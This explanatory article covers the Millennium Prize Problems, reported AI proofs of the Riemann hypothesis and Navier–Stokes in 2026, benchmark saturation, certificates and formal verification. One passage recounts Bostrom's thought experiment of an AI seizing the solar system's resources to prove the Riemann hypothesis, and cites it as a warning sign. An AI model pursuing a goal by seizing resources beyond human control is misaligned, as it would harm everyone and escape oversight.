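# Famous open mathematical problems as measures of AI capability

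## The Millennium Prize Problems and their link to AI

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, announced in Paris in 2000, with a prize of 1 million dollars for each. Over the next twenty-six years, people solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November 2026, AI systems settled two more, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids and the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. P versus NP, the best-known problem in theoretical computer science, is still open. Mathematicians value these problems mostly for the ideas that a solution would need. People who study AI are interested in them as fixed points for judging how capable AI systems have become, and some treat a solution as a warning of danger.

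### Conjectures, proofs and open problems

A proof is a chain of reasoning in which each step follows logically from axioms (the agreed starting assumptions) or from results already proved. Mathematicians call a proved statement a theorem. For example, we can prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. Every odd number is one more than twice some whole number, so the two numbers are $2a+1$ and $2b+1$, and their sum is $2(a+b+1)$, which is even. This argument covers infinitely many pairs, which checking them one at a time could never do.

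A conjecture is a precise statement proposed as probably true, without a proof. Even a great deal of evidence for a conjecture can mislead. For example, mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many primes (whole numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves) there are up to a given number. For numbers up to $10^{19}$, the estimate is never below the true count, according to plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis is solved, what changes?*, a fact-checking page. But the natural conjecture that this holds for all numbers is false. There is a proof that the true count overtakes the estimate somewhere around $1.4\times 10^{316}$, far beyond what a computer could reach by counting.

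An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has settled. Most famous ones are conjectures, which either a proof or a disproof would settle. A few instead require the solver to construct a mathematical object and show that it has certain properties.

### The seven problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute's founding scientific board (Alain Connes, Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten) chose the seven problems after consulting other mathematicians. *The Millennium Prize Problems* (Carlson, Jaffe and Wiles), the book of official statements, contrasts the list with the twenty-three problems that David Hilbert presented in Paris in 1900. Hilbert was setting new challenges, whereas the board wanted to record the hardest questions mathematicians were already struggling with. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists, is the oldest of the seven. The institute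 dates it to 1859 and the youngest, P versus NP, to 1971. In an essay in the same book, the historian Jeremy Gray describes a good problem as one that existing methods cannot solve and whose solution would bring a real advance in knowledge.

This is how the seven stood on 6 December 2026:

- Poincaré conjecture (proved). Take a three-dimensional space that is finite in extent and has no edge, and in which every closed loop can shrink to a point. According to the conjecture, any such space is a three-dimensional sphere, give or take some stretching and bending. Grigori Perelman proved it in preprints of 2002 and 2003. The institute awarded the prize in 2010, and Perelman turned the money down, as the Taiwanese reporter 陳 (2026), in *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半*, recounts.
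- Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness (settled). The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. The question is whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever, or whether it can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. AI agents at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, found a flow that blows up, as reported in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). A smooth outside force acts on the fluid in their example. Critics call that a loophole, but the official wording allows it.
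- Riemann hypothesis (proved). This is a statement about where a certain function equals zero, with consequences for how evenly the primes are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had developed with the company's model Claude. It is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities verified it the next day.
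- P versus NP (open). If a solution to a problem is quick to check, must there also be a quick way of finding one? The question was still open on 3 December, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI.
- Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture (open). An elliptic curve is the solution set of a certain kind of cubic equation in two variables. Its rank measures how plentiful the solutions in fractions are. According to the conjecture, one can read the rank off a function built by counting solutions in remainder arithmetic, one prime at a time: the rank equals the number of times that function vanishes at the point 1. OpenAI has announced partial results.
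- Hodge conjecture (open). Systems of polynomial equations define geometric shapes, often in many dimensions. The conjecture is that certain features of such a shape, which topologists can detect without looking at the equations, always come from smaller shapes inside it that polynomial equations also define. Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems*, a set of plain descriptions, gives dimension four as the first unknown case. Here too OpenAI has partial results.
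- Yang–Mills existence and mass gap (half solved, so open). Yang–Mills theory describes the force that holds quarks together inside protons. A solver must construct the quantum version of the theory rigorously in four dimensions, and then prove that it has a "mass gap", meaning that no particle in it is lighter than some fixed positive mass. OpenAI's AI did the construction. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that it passed their tests; their committee includes Jaffe, who wrote the official statement of the problem with Witten. Nobody has proved the mass gap.

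A second, stronger claim about Navier–Stokes came on 20 November, when Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a proof that blow-up happens even with no outside force. 陳 notes that, as of 29 November, they had not released the computer calculation central to the proof. The September result does not depend on their proof.

MathWorld's encyclopedia entry *Millennium Prize Problems* gives each problem's mathematical status next to the Clay Mathematics Institute's own label, and the two differ. On 23 November the institute listed both Navier–Stokes and Riemann as "Active". Its labels lag behind events by design, because its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years before it will consider a prize. The institute is less cautious in its announcements. Its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes that problem as apparently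 settled, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) calls the finding and formal verification of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance".

### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes in one number $s$ and returns another. The input may be a complex number, $s = \sigma + it$, where $i$ is a square root of $-1$. One can picture it as a point on a plane, with the real part $\sigma$ measured across and the imaginary part $t$ measured upwards. Wherever the real part is greater than 1, the function is an infinite sum:

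$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \cdots$$

At $s=2$, for instance, the sum is $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \cdots$, or about 1.645. The sum stops converging further to the left on the plane, but analytic continuation extends the function smoothly, and in exactly one way, to every remaining point except $s=1$, where the function goes to infinity.

A zero of the function is an input at which $\zeta(s)=0$. The negative even numbers $-2, -4, -6, \dots$ are all zeros, called trivial because they are well understood. The infinitely many others lie in the vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The first one above the horizontal axis is near $\tfrac12 + 14.13i$. *The Riemann Hypothesis*, Bombieri's official statement of the problem, gives the conjecture that the non-trivial zeros of $\zeta(s)$ have real part equal to $\tfrac12$, which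 would put them all on a single vertical line.

It is far from obvious what this has to do with primes. The bridge is an identity that Leonhard Euler published in 1748:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p\ \text{prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}$$

Each factor on the right equals $1 + p^{-s} + p^{-2s} + \cdots$. Multiplying these sums together gives the term $n^{-s}$ exactly once for every positive whole number $n$, because every whole number breaks into primes in exactly one way. The left side therefore involves all the whole numbers and the right side only the primes, so any fact about the function is indirectly a fact about primes.

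Bernhard Riemann made the connection precise in 1859 with a formula that expresses the number of primes up to $x$ in terms of the zeros. The formula has a smooth main part and a wave-like correction for each non-trivial zero. Each correction grows roughly like $x$ raised to the real part of its zero. The zeros are symmetric about the line at $\tfrac12$, so any zero to the left of the line would have a partner equally far to the right, with a larger correction. The number of primes therefore stays as close as possible to the smooth estimate when every zero is on the line. Riemann thought it "very likely" that they all were, but after a few quick attempts at a proof he put the matter aside as unnecessary for his immediate purpose. By the time Bombieri wrote the official statement, other mathematicians had checked by computer that the first 1.5 billion zeros lie on the line and had proved that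 more than 40% of all zeros do.

A worked example shows what the hypothesis buys. Around a large number $t$, roughly one whole number in every $\ln t$ is prime (about one in 14 near a million), where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Adding up that density gives the estimate that came up earlier, the logarithmic integral:

$$\mathrm{li}(x) = \int_0^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}$$

There are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000, and $\mathrm{li}(1{,}000{,}000)$ is too high by about 130. How wrong could it have been? Lowell Schoenfeld proved in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every $x$ from 2,657 upwards the error is smaller than

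$$\frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}$$

For a million, the square root is 1,000 and the logarithm is about 13.82, so the bound is $13{,}820 / 25.13$, or about 550. The actual error is 24% of this bound, according to plusbeauxjours.

The bound adds little at a million, where a laptop can count the primes directly, but it is useful for numbers too large for that. Up to $10^{40}$ there are about $1.1\times 10^{38}$ primes, and Schoenfeld's formula puts the error of the estimate below $3.7\times 10^{20}$, so roughly the first seventeen digits are right. Before November 2026, this guarantee and hundreds of other theorems were conditional on the Riemann hypothesis. That condition is no longer needed for any of them.

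### P versus NP

P versus NP is about how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. Cook (2022) gives the official statement in *The P versus NP Problem*. It deals with decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions that can be asked about any input, such as whether a number is composite or whether a map has a route that visits every city once.

Let $n$ be the number of symbols in an algorithm's input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed number $k$, it takes at most $n^k + k$ steps on every input of length $n$. P is the class of decision problems that have such an algorithm. Polynomial time is the conventional definition of "feasible" because exponentials grow much faster than polynomials. With $n=100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth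 of a second. On the same computer, an algorithm that takes $2^n$ steps would need about forty trillion years. The definition is imperfect because, as Cook points out, a program needing $n^{100}$ steps counts as polynomial but could never finish even with $n=10$. Cook thinks that problems that arise naturally are feasible exactly when they have a polynomial-time algorithm.

NP is the class of decision problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure $R$ and a fixed $k$ such that, for every input $w$,

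$$\text{the answer for } w \text{ is yes} \iff \text{there is a } y \text{ with } |y| \le |w|^k \text{ and } R(w,y)$$

The bars stand for length, and $y$ is the certificate, a short piece of information that lets anyone confirm a "yes" answer quickly. For example, 83 is a certificate that 8,051 is composite, because $83 \times 97 = 8{,}051$. The definition requires nothing of "no" answers, which may have no short certificate. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", a name taken from an older definition, and not for "not polynomial".

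Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker that can solve the problem outright does not need a certificate. It is not known whether every problem in NP is also in P, which would make the two classes equal. Most researchers expect that they are not equal.

The standard example of a problem in NP is a logic puzzle that goes by the name of satisfiability. Here is a small one, Cook's own with the letters changed. Choose true or false for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ so that all four lines hold:

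1. $a$ is true, or $b$ is true, or $c$ is true.
2. $a$ is false, or $b$ is true, or $c$ is false.
3. $a$ is true, or $b$ is false, or $d$ is true.
4. $a$ is false, or $c$ is false, or $d$ is false.

One answer is to make $a$ and $b$ true and $c$ and $d$ false. Line 1 holds because $a$ is true, line 2 because $b$ is true, line 3 because $a$ is true, and line 4 because $c$ is false. Checking an answer this way takes one step per line, so a puzzle with a thousand lines would take a thousand steps. Finding an answer by trying every combination is feasible with four letters, which allow only 16, but not with 300, which allow about $2\times 10^{90}$. Much cleverer methods exist, but no known method runs in polynomial time on every puzzle of this type.

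Computer scientists call the puzzles with three conditions to a line 3-SAT. Cook proved in 1971 that 3-SAT is NP-complete, so one can translate any problem in NP into such a puzzle in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time and show that P equals NP. To prove that P does not equal NP, one would have to rule out every possible polynomial-time method for 3-SAT, including those nobody has thought of.

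### Measuring what AI can do

An AI system's capability is what it is able to do, which may differ from what it usually does or what its developers hoped it would do. Researchers usually measure capability with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They might write 500 questions with known answers, run each system on all of them, and compare the percentages they get right. This works well as long as the systems get a fair number of questions wrong.

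A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing systems as their scores approach the maximum. Suppose one system answers 485 of 500 questions correctly and another answers 490. The gap is one percentage point, and chance in which questions were included can shift each score by about that much. Suppose also that ten answers in the key are wrong, which is not unusual for hard questions. A flawless system would then score 490, and one that scored 500 would have to be reproducing the errors in the key. Researchers call such a benchmark saturated. Newer systems may be far better than older ones, but their scores can no longer reflect the difference. A harder set of questions helps for a while, but writing it takes expert labour, and the experts can still only use questions whose answers they know. Once those answers are on the internet, they can also end up in the training data for the next system,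 and a high score may then be partly memory.

Open problems seemed to avoid most of these difficulties. They have no answer key that could contain errors or leak, and a system cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist. Their difficulty can also be judged, at least roughly, from past failures instead of a test-writer's guess. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. The best-known problems also seemed to require more than skilful use of known techniques. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March 2026 that one reason to prize such problems is that a proof would almost certainly force mathematicians to invent a new kind of mathematics or find a link between previously unconnected areas. In 2000, the Clay board wanted to draw public attention to the frontier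 of mathematics and reward achievement there. It was not designing a test, and a list of seven very hard questions is an odd format for one.

Writers on AI discussed the Riemann hypothesis well before any system could attempt it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that is asked to prove the hypothesis and converts the solar system into computing hardware to do so. The proof in that story is only the goal that a dangerous machine happens to have. In a post that Williams quotes, written shortly after Alpöge's announcement, the long-standing AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign.

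## Which problems have solutions that are easy to check

A mathematical problem can serve as a measure of AI, or as a warning, only if people can tell a correct solution from a wrong one. Sometimes that takes five minutes with a calculator. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that, for every $n$ above 2, it takes at least $n$ separate $n$th powers to add up to another $n$th power. Four fifth powers, for example, should never add up to a fifth power. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, until Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, published this equation:

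$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5$$

Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Lander and Parkin disproved this by finding that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵, where both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The five numbers are a certificate, meaning that anyone can confirm the result by multiplying and adding, without trusting Lander and Parkin or knowing how they did it. Finding the numbers took a search on a CDC 6600, the most powerful computer of its time. There are about 18 million ways to choose four positive whole numbers below 144, and nobody knew beforehand that searching up to 144 would be enough.

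A certificate confirms only one claim. Lander and Parkin also reported that their example was the smallest, but arithmetic on the five numbers can't confirm that, so a sceptic would have to repeat the search.

The gap can be much wider than this. Notes on the Fermat's Library copy of Lander and Parkin's paper describe how Noam Elkies refuted the conjecture for fourth powers in 1986:

$$2682440^4 + 15365639^4 + 18796760^4 = 20615673^4$$

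There are more than $10^{21}$ ways to choose three numbers of this size, too many to try one by one. Elkies found his using the theory of elliptic curves instead. Checking them still takes one line of arithmetic, and the check would be the same if an AI had produced them.

### A formal proof as a certificate

Most theorems have no certificate that short, but a sufficiently detailed proof is also a certificate. Every line of a formal proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed list of rules. A program can check the proof line by line in time roughly proportional to its length, though a single step can require a long calculation. Searching for a proof can take much longer, because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about $10^{1699}$ strings of 1,000 symbols. A good search method skips nearly all of them, but no method is known to be fast in every case.

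In a letter to the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel (1956) asked how wide this gap has to be. He considered the best possible program for deciding whether a logical formula $F$ has a proof $n$ symbols long. If $\varphi(n)$ is the most steps the program takes on any formula, Gödel's question is how fast $\varphi(n)$ grows as $n$ increases.

The time a program needs to determine whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols must grow at least as fast as $k \cdot n$, for some constant $k$. Gödel thought the consequences would be "of the greatest importance" if it grew no faster than that, or even like $k \cdot n^2$. A mathematician with a yes-or-no question could choose an $n$ so large that longer proofs were not worth thinking about, run the program, and drop the question if it found no proof. A machine could then take over the mathematician's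 thinking on such questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

Gödel considered this entirely possible. The only known lower bound was $k \cdot n$. If there are $N$ candidate proofs of length $n$, then $n$ is roughly proportional to $\log N$, so a program that took $k \cdot n$ steps would cut the work from $N$ to about $\log N$. Number theorists had already achieved cuts of that size in other finite problems. Gödel wondered whether the same was possible for testing whether a number is prime, and in 2002 Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time test.

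According to *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory* (Urquhart, 2014), the letter came to light only around 1989, and its question can be seen as the first formulation of P versus NP. Cook's 1971 work therefore did not draw on it. The connection between the letter's question and P versus NP is exact, because Buss (1995) proved in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* that deciding whether a formula has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is NP-complete, even in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

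For the richer logic in Gödel's letter, which also has "for all" and "there is", the problem of detecting short proofs is in NP because the proof itself is the certificate. The bound $n$ has to count towards the length of the input, as if it were written in tally marks, because otherwise a very short input could have an enormous certificate. Any satisfiability puzzle can also be turned into a question about short proofs. For example, in Cook's four-line puzzle about $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, one can read "true" as "red" and form the sentence "If some object is red and some object is not, then there are objects $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ for which all four lines hold." If the puzzle has a solution, one can prove the sentence briefly by choosing a colour for each letter and checking the lines. If the puzzle has no solution, the sentence is false in a world with one red object and one blue one, so it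 has no proof of any length. A fast method for detecting short proofs would therefore solve every satisfiability puzzle quickly, and so every problem in NP.

Gödel's choice to count symbols rather than lines matters because a line can be any length, so a limit on lines leaves infinitely many candidate proofs. Buss showed in *The undecidability of k-provability* (1991) that, for a standard proof system, no program can decide in every case whether a formula has a proof of at most $k$ lines.

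Was Gödel too hopeful about proofs? In a lecture on the letter, Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, sets out an argument that he was:

1. Discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and for machines, even when they work together.
2. Some of this difficulty comes down to questions of whether a given statement has a proof of moderate length.
3. So no program can feasibly answer such questions.

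The argument's weak point is the word "inherently" in premise 1. Centuries of slow progress are good evidence that mathematics is hard for the methods people have tried, but weaker evidence that it is hard for all possible methods. The AI proofs of 2026 make premise 1 look less secure, but they do not refute the conclusion, because they concern only a handful of statements and $\varphi(n)$ depends on the worst formula of each length.

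### Families of puzzles and single statements

A problem in NP has infinitely many possible inputs, and the definition of NP concerns how the work grows as those inputs get longer. The Riemann hypothesis and "P equals NP" are each a single statement with no longer versions, so there is no growth to measure. It is therefore a category mistake to say, as people sometimes do, that either is in NP, even though the Riemann hypothesis has been hard to prove and a formal proof of it would be easy to check.

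Either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" can, in a single step, correctly answer whether P equals NP, but we need a proof to know which one does.

Gödel's task connects the two ideas. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols is a family of puzzles in NP, and each open problem supplies one input to it. So people would check a solution to P versus NP as they would any other theorem, by going through a proof. The problem is about finding and checking solutions, but that does not make its own proof easier or harder to check.

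### What a single counterexample can settle

Euler's conjecture was a claim about all whole numbers, and each case could be checked by arithmetic. One counterexample was therefore enough to refute it, though checking cases one by one could never have proved it. At first sight, the Riemann hypothesis doesn't seem checkable in this way, because it concerns the zeros of a function on the complex plane, and their coordinates have infinitely many decimal places.

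But it has an equivalent form that does. Let $\sigma(n)$ be the sum of all the divisors of $n$, and let $H_n$ be the harmonic number $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \cdots + \tfrac1n$. Lagarias (2001), in *An Elementary Problem Equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis*, proved that the Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if every whole number $n \ge 1$ satisfies

$$\sigma(n) \le H_n + e^{H_n} \ln(H_n)$$

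For $n = 12$, the divisors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, which add up to 28. The harmonic number $H_{12}$ is about 3.103, its exponential is about 22.269 and its logarithm is about 1.1324. The right-hand side is then $3.103 + 22.269 \times 1.1324$, or about 28.32, so the inequality holds narrowly. It holds easily for $n = 13$, where the divisors add up to only 14 and the right-hand side is about 31.

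Lagarias gives a rough explanation of why divisors are connected to the zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, the primes would in some places run unusually far ahead of the smooth estimate $\mathrm{li}(x)$. Multiplying together all the primes up to such a place, each raised to a suitable power, should give a number whose divisors add up to slightly too much. Guy Robin had turned this idea into a theorem in 1984, with an inequality for all $n$ from 5,041 upwards. Lagarias rewrote the inequality without special constants, and a computer check covered the numbers up to 5,040.

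A counterexample would have to be very large, as Lagarias notes, and would break the inequality only slightly, but it would still be a good certificate. MacArevey (2026) proved in *On the Lagarias Inequality and Superabundant Numbers* that the smallest one would have to be "superabundant", meaning that $\sigma(n)/n$ is larger than for any smaller number. Such numbers, of which 12 is one, have many small prime factors. That helps because the quick way to calculate $\sigma(n)$ uses the prime factorisation, as *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains. For example, $\sigma(12) = \sigma(4) \times \sigma(3) = 7 \times 4 = 28$. Nor would anyone need to add up the harmonic number term by term, since $H_n$ is very close to $\ln n + 0.5772$. The finder could publish the number with its factors, and others could check it much as they would check Lander and Parkin's equation.

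The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 rules out any counterexample. Until then, a single number $n$ might have refuted the hypothesis, as a counterexample refuted Euler's conjecture. A proof could never have been that simple, because it had to cover every $n$.

No single number can refute either answer to P versus NP, so the certificate has to be a proof. If P equals NP, some program solves every satisfiability puzzle in polynomial time. A program that quickly solved a million hard puzzles would be striking evidence for this, but the claim covers infinitely many puzzles, and the next one might take the program a trillion years. Finding a puzzle that one program can't solve quickly wouldn't show that every other program fails too.

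### The seven problems compared

The table below applies these distinctions to all seven problems. "Yes" means that the conjecture is true, or that P equals NP.

| Problem | Is the statement precise? | A solution if the answer is yes | A solution if the answer is no | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | Yes | A proof covering every space of the given kind, such as Perelman's | One space built from finitely many pieces, with a calculation that its loops shrink and that it is not a sphere | Whether a proof written for human readers has gaps |
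| Riemann hypothesis | Yes | A proof covering every zero, such as the Lean proof of 2026 | One whole number that breaks Lagarias's inequality | Whether the formal definition of the zeta function is the usual one |
| P versus NP | Yes | A program, with a proof that it is correct and fast on every input | A proof that no such program exists | Whether the formal definitions of a computer and a certificate match Cook's |
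| Navier–Stokes | Yes, in four versions | A proof that every flow without an outside force stays smooth | A starting flow and a force, with a proof that no smooth flow continues for ever | Whether blow-up under a force answers the question people cared about |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | Yes | A proof covering every elliptic curve | One curve whose rank is wrong, in some cases with a proof that it is wrong | Whether a corrected version of the conjecture would survive the counterexample |
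| Hodge conjecture | Yes on paper, not yet in Lean | A proof covering every shape and every feature of the right type | One feature of one shape, with a proof that it does not come from smaller shapes | Whether a formal version is faithful, and whether a corrected conjecture would survive |
| Yang–Mills | Only in part | A construction for every allowed version of the theory, with a proof of the mass gap | A proof that some version does not exist or has no mass gap | Whether the theory constructed is really Yang–Mills theory |

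Even a single counterexample can be hard to check. Suppose someone proposed an elliptic curve whose rank is higher than the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture predicts. They could list five independent solutions to show that the rank is at least five, then calculate that the curve's function or one of its first four derivatives is nonzero at the point 1, which would mean that the predicted rank is at most four. A sufficiently accurate calculation can establish that a value is not zero. If the rank were instead lower than predicted, they would have to prove that certain values are exactly zero, because a computed result of 0.000000 could be a very small nonzero number. The Hodge conjecture has a similar difficulty, since a counterexample has to rule out infinitely many combinations of smaller shapes.

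The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022) treats answers in either direction alike for P versus NP and Navier–Stokes. For the other five problems, the institute decides whether a counterexample "effectively resolves" the problem. If the problem would survive after rewording or the removal of a special case, the counterexample's author may receive only a small award from other funds. Even if a machine confirmed a counterexample, the institute would still have to judge whether it resolved the problem.

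A problem that is precise on paper can still be hard to state correctly in a formal language. The project *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* states the seven problems in Lean without trying to solve them. Five of the statements are ready for someone to prove. The other two, Hodge and Yang–Mills, are marked as incomplete. For Hodge, the main obstacle is that Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, lacks several of the necessary concepts.

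Some of the project's earlier mistakes would have made a famous problem very easy. Until September 2026, its definition of a certificate was so loose that every decision problem counted as being in NP. Since some decision problems can't be solved by any program, "P does not equal NP" would have followed in a few lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard showed that the project's version of the Hodge conjecture was true only because its definition of a geometric shape allowed only shapes with no points. If that had been fixed, another gap in the definitions would have made the statement false. Lean would have correctly accepted a proof based on any of these mistakes, because the proof would have followed from the definitions as written.

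### The four versions of the Navier–Stokes problem

*Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), the official description of the problem, lists four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution.

- (A) The fluid fills all of space and there is no outside force. Every smooth starting flow that dies away quickly at large distances continues smoothly for ever, with bounded energy.
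- (B) The same holds when the flow repeats itself at regular intervals in all three directions, like a three-dimensional wallpaper pattern.
- (C) In unbounded space, there are a smooth starting flow and a smooth outside force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for ever.
- (D) The same breakdown happens in the repeating case.

Fefferman said he wanted to give solvers some leeway without losing the heart of the problem. But in (C), the force and all its rates of change must fade faster than any power of distance and time.

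At least one of (A) and (C) must be true, and both could be. If (A) is false, some flow breaks down with no force acting on it, and because zero is an allowed force, (C) is true. Both are true if fluids with no force acting on them always stay smooth but a carefully chosen force can make one break down. OpenAI's system established (C) and (D) for a fluid that starts at rest, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports. This settles the official problem but leaves open whether (A) and (B) are true. The claim that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced in November concerns that question.

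The overlap can make a formal version of the problem too easy to prove. The statement "at least one of (A), (B), (C) and (D) is true", which seems a natural way to combine the alternatives, follows from the argument about zero force and a rescaling of the equations, without any fluid dynamics. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* included a combined target of this sort, removed it in June 2026, reintroduced it in July and removed it again in September. The project now includes the easy proof as a warning.

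Fefferman's text also needed a correction. In the repeating case, the original wording did not require the pressure to repeat along with the flow. A pressure that kept falling in one direction would push the fluid just as an outside force does. An erratum now adds the requirement.

### What counts as a Yang–Mills theory

Experts agree about what someone has to prove for the other problems, but not for Yang–Mills. In the official description, *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Jaffe and Witten acknowledge that there was not yet a precise definition of a quantum gauge theory in four dimensions (Yang–Mills theories are a type of gauge theory). Part of the task was to supply that definition.

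Some requirements of the Yang–Mills problem are exact. A solution has to cover every "compact simple gauge group". The gauge group is the set of symmetries that determines the version of the theory; SU(3), for example, gives the theory of the strong nuclear force. The theory must also satisfy axioms at least as strong as those in two published lists. Both lists are precise, and so is the mass gap condition.

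These axioms describe quantum field theories in general, though, and the requirements that make one of them Yang–Mills are vague. Jaffe and Witten want its fields to correspond to certain expressions in the classical theory, and its behaviour at short distances to match the predictions physicists make by approximate methods, "as described in textbooks". In 2017 a mathematician who was writing all the Clay problems in a formal language got stuck on these requirements, although the other problems had seemed routine to formalise. *What is a precise mathematical statement of the Yang-Mills and mass gap*, a question on the forum PhysicsOverflow, describes the problem as an under-specified request to develop a theory, not a mathematical conjecture. Someone replied that the official wording was probably as precise as current knowledge allowed.

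After OpenAI submitted its construction, Douglas and colleagues said on 3 November 2026 that their main work was comparing the definitions and statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Later that month they reported that the theorem OpenAI had first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak, because even a valid proof of it would not have shown that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. Their caution was reasonable, since a two-dimensional toy model is enough to satisfy the existence part of the formal statement in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*.

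A stranger can compare the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis with a textbook in a few minutes, but most people judging the Yang–Mills construction have to rely on a few experts' judgement that the tests are the right ones. Jaffe is one of those experts, which makes their judgement easier to trust.

### Questions that turn out to be undecidable

A solution could also be a proof that the usual axioms cannot settle the question. Such a question is called "undecidable", but the word has two meanings. Gödel proved that in a suitable system of axioms, some individual statements can be neither proved nor refuted. Alan Turing later proved that no single program can determine, for every formula, whether it is provable. *godels lost letter* (2009) reproduces a passage in which Turing distinguishes the two results. Only Gödel's kind of undecidability can apply to a single problem. Turing's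 theorem is about an infinite family of questions, so it gives no reason to think that any particular open problem is hopeless.

When a problem is undecidable, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute the statement, a proof of that fact can still be checked. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, was the first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list. Gödel showed that the standard axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, both assuming that the axioms are free of contradiction. Both results have ordinary proofs, which mathematicians have since checked in Lean.

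If the Riemann hypothesis is false, some number violates Lagarias's inequality, and a finite calculation with that number would refute the hypothesis. A proof that the axioms cannot refute the hypothesis would therefore prove it true. The same argument does not work for P versus NP, because no finite calculation of this kind could refute either answer. A proof that the axioms cannot settle P versus NP might leave open which answer is true. The Clay rules do not cover this outcome, so the institute would have to decide whether such a proof satisfactorily answered the official question.

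### Proofs too long for people to read

Checking time grows only in line with a proof's length, but a clear and simple statement may be true and provable and still have no proof short enough for anyone to check. Choose a large number $N$ and consider the statement "these axioms lead to no contradiction in any proof of at most $N$ symbols". The statement is short even when $N$ is $10^{100}$, because one can write $N$ as a formula. If the axioms are consistent, the statement is true. But Buss describes theorems by Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák which imply that its shortest proof from the same axioms is nearly $N$ symbols long. For $N = 10^{100}$, that is far more symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Stronger axioms can shorten the proof enormously, as Gödel pointed out in 1936.

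Nobody has shown that a Millennium problem is like this, and the proofs so far have been manageable for computers, though not all of them for people. The written version of OpenAI's Yang–Mills construction has 1,147 pages, according to Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*. A team of specialists could work through that given enough time. The Riemann proof is much longer. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 Lean files. In the format that independent checking programs read, the proof takes up about 61.6 billion bytes, or some twenty million pages at 3,000 characters to a page. No one will ever read it through, but several of those programs accepted it on the day of its release.

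A person can read the statement, which is a single line in Lean. A reader who is satisfied with that line and the definitions it uses can leave checking the twenty million pages to a machine.

The 2018 Clay rules assume that people will read the proof. In deciding whether mathematicians generally accept a solution, the institute may consider the articles, books, conferences and prizes devoted to it. These all depend on the proof giving people ideas to discuss. The institute may also relax its requirements for the journal where a solution is published if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.

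## How a computer checks a proof, and what a pass leaves unsettled

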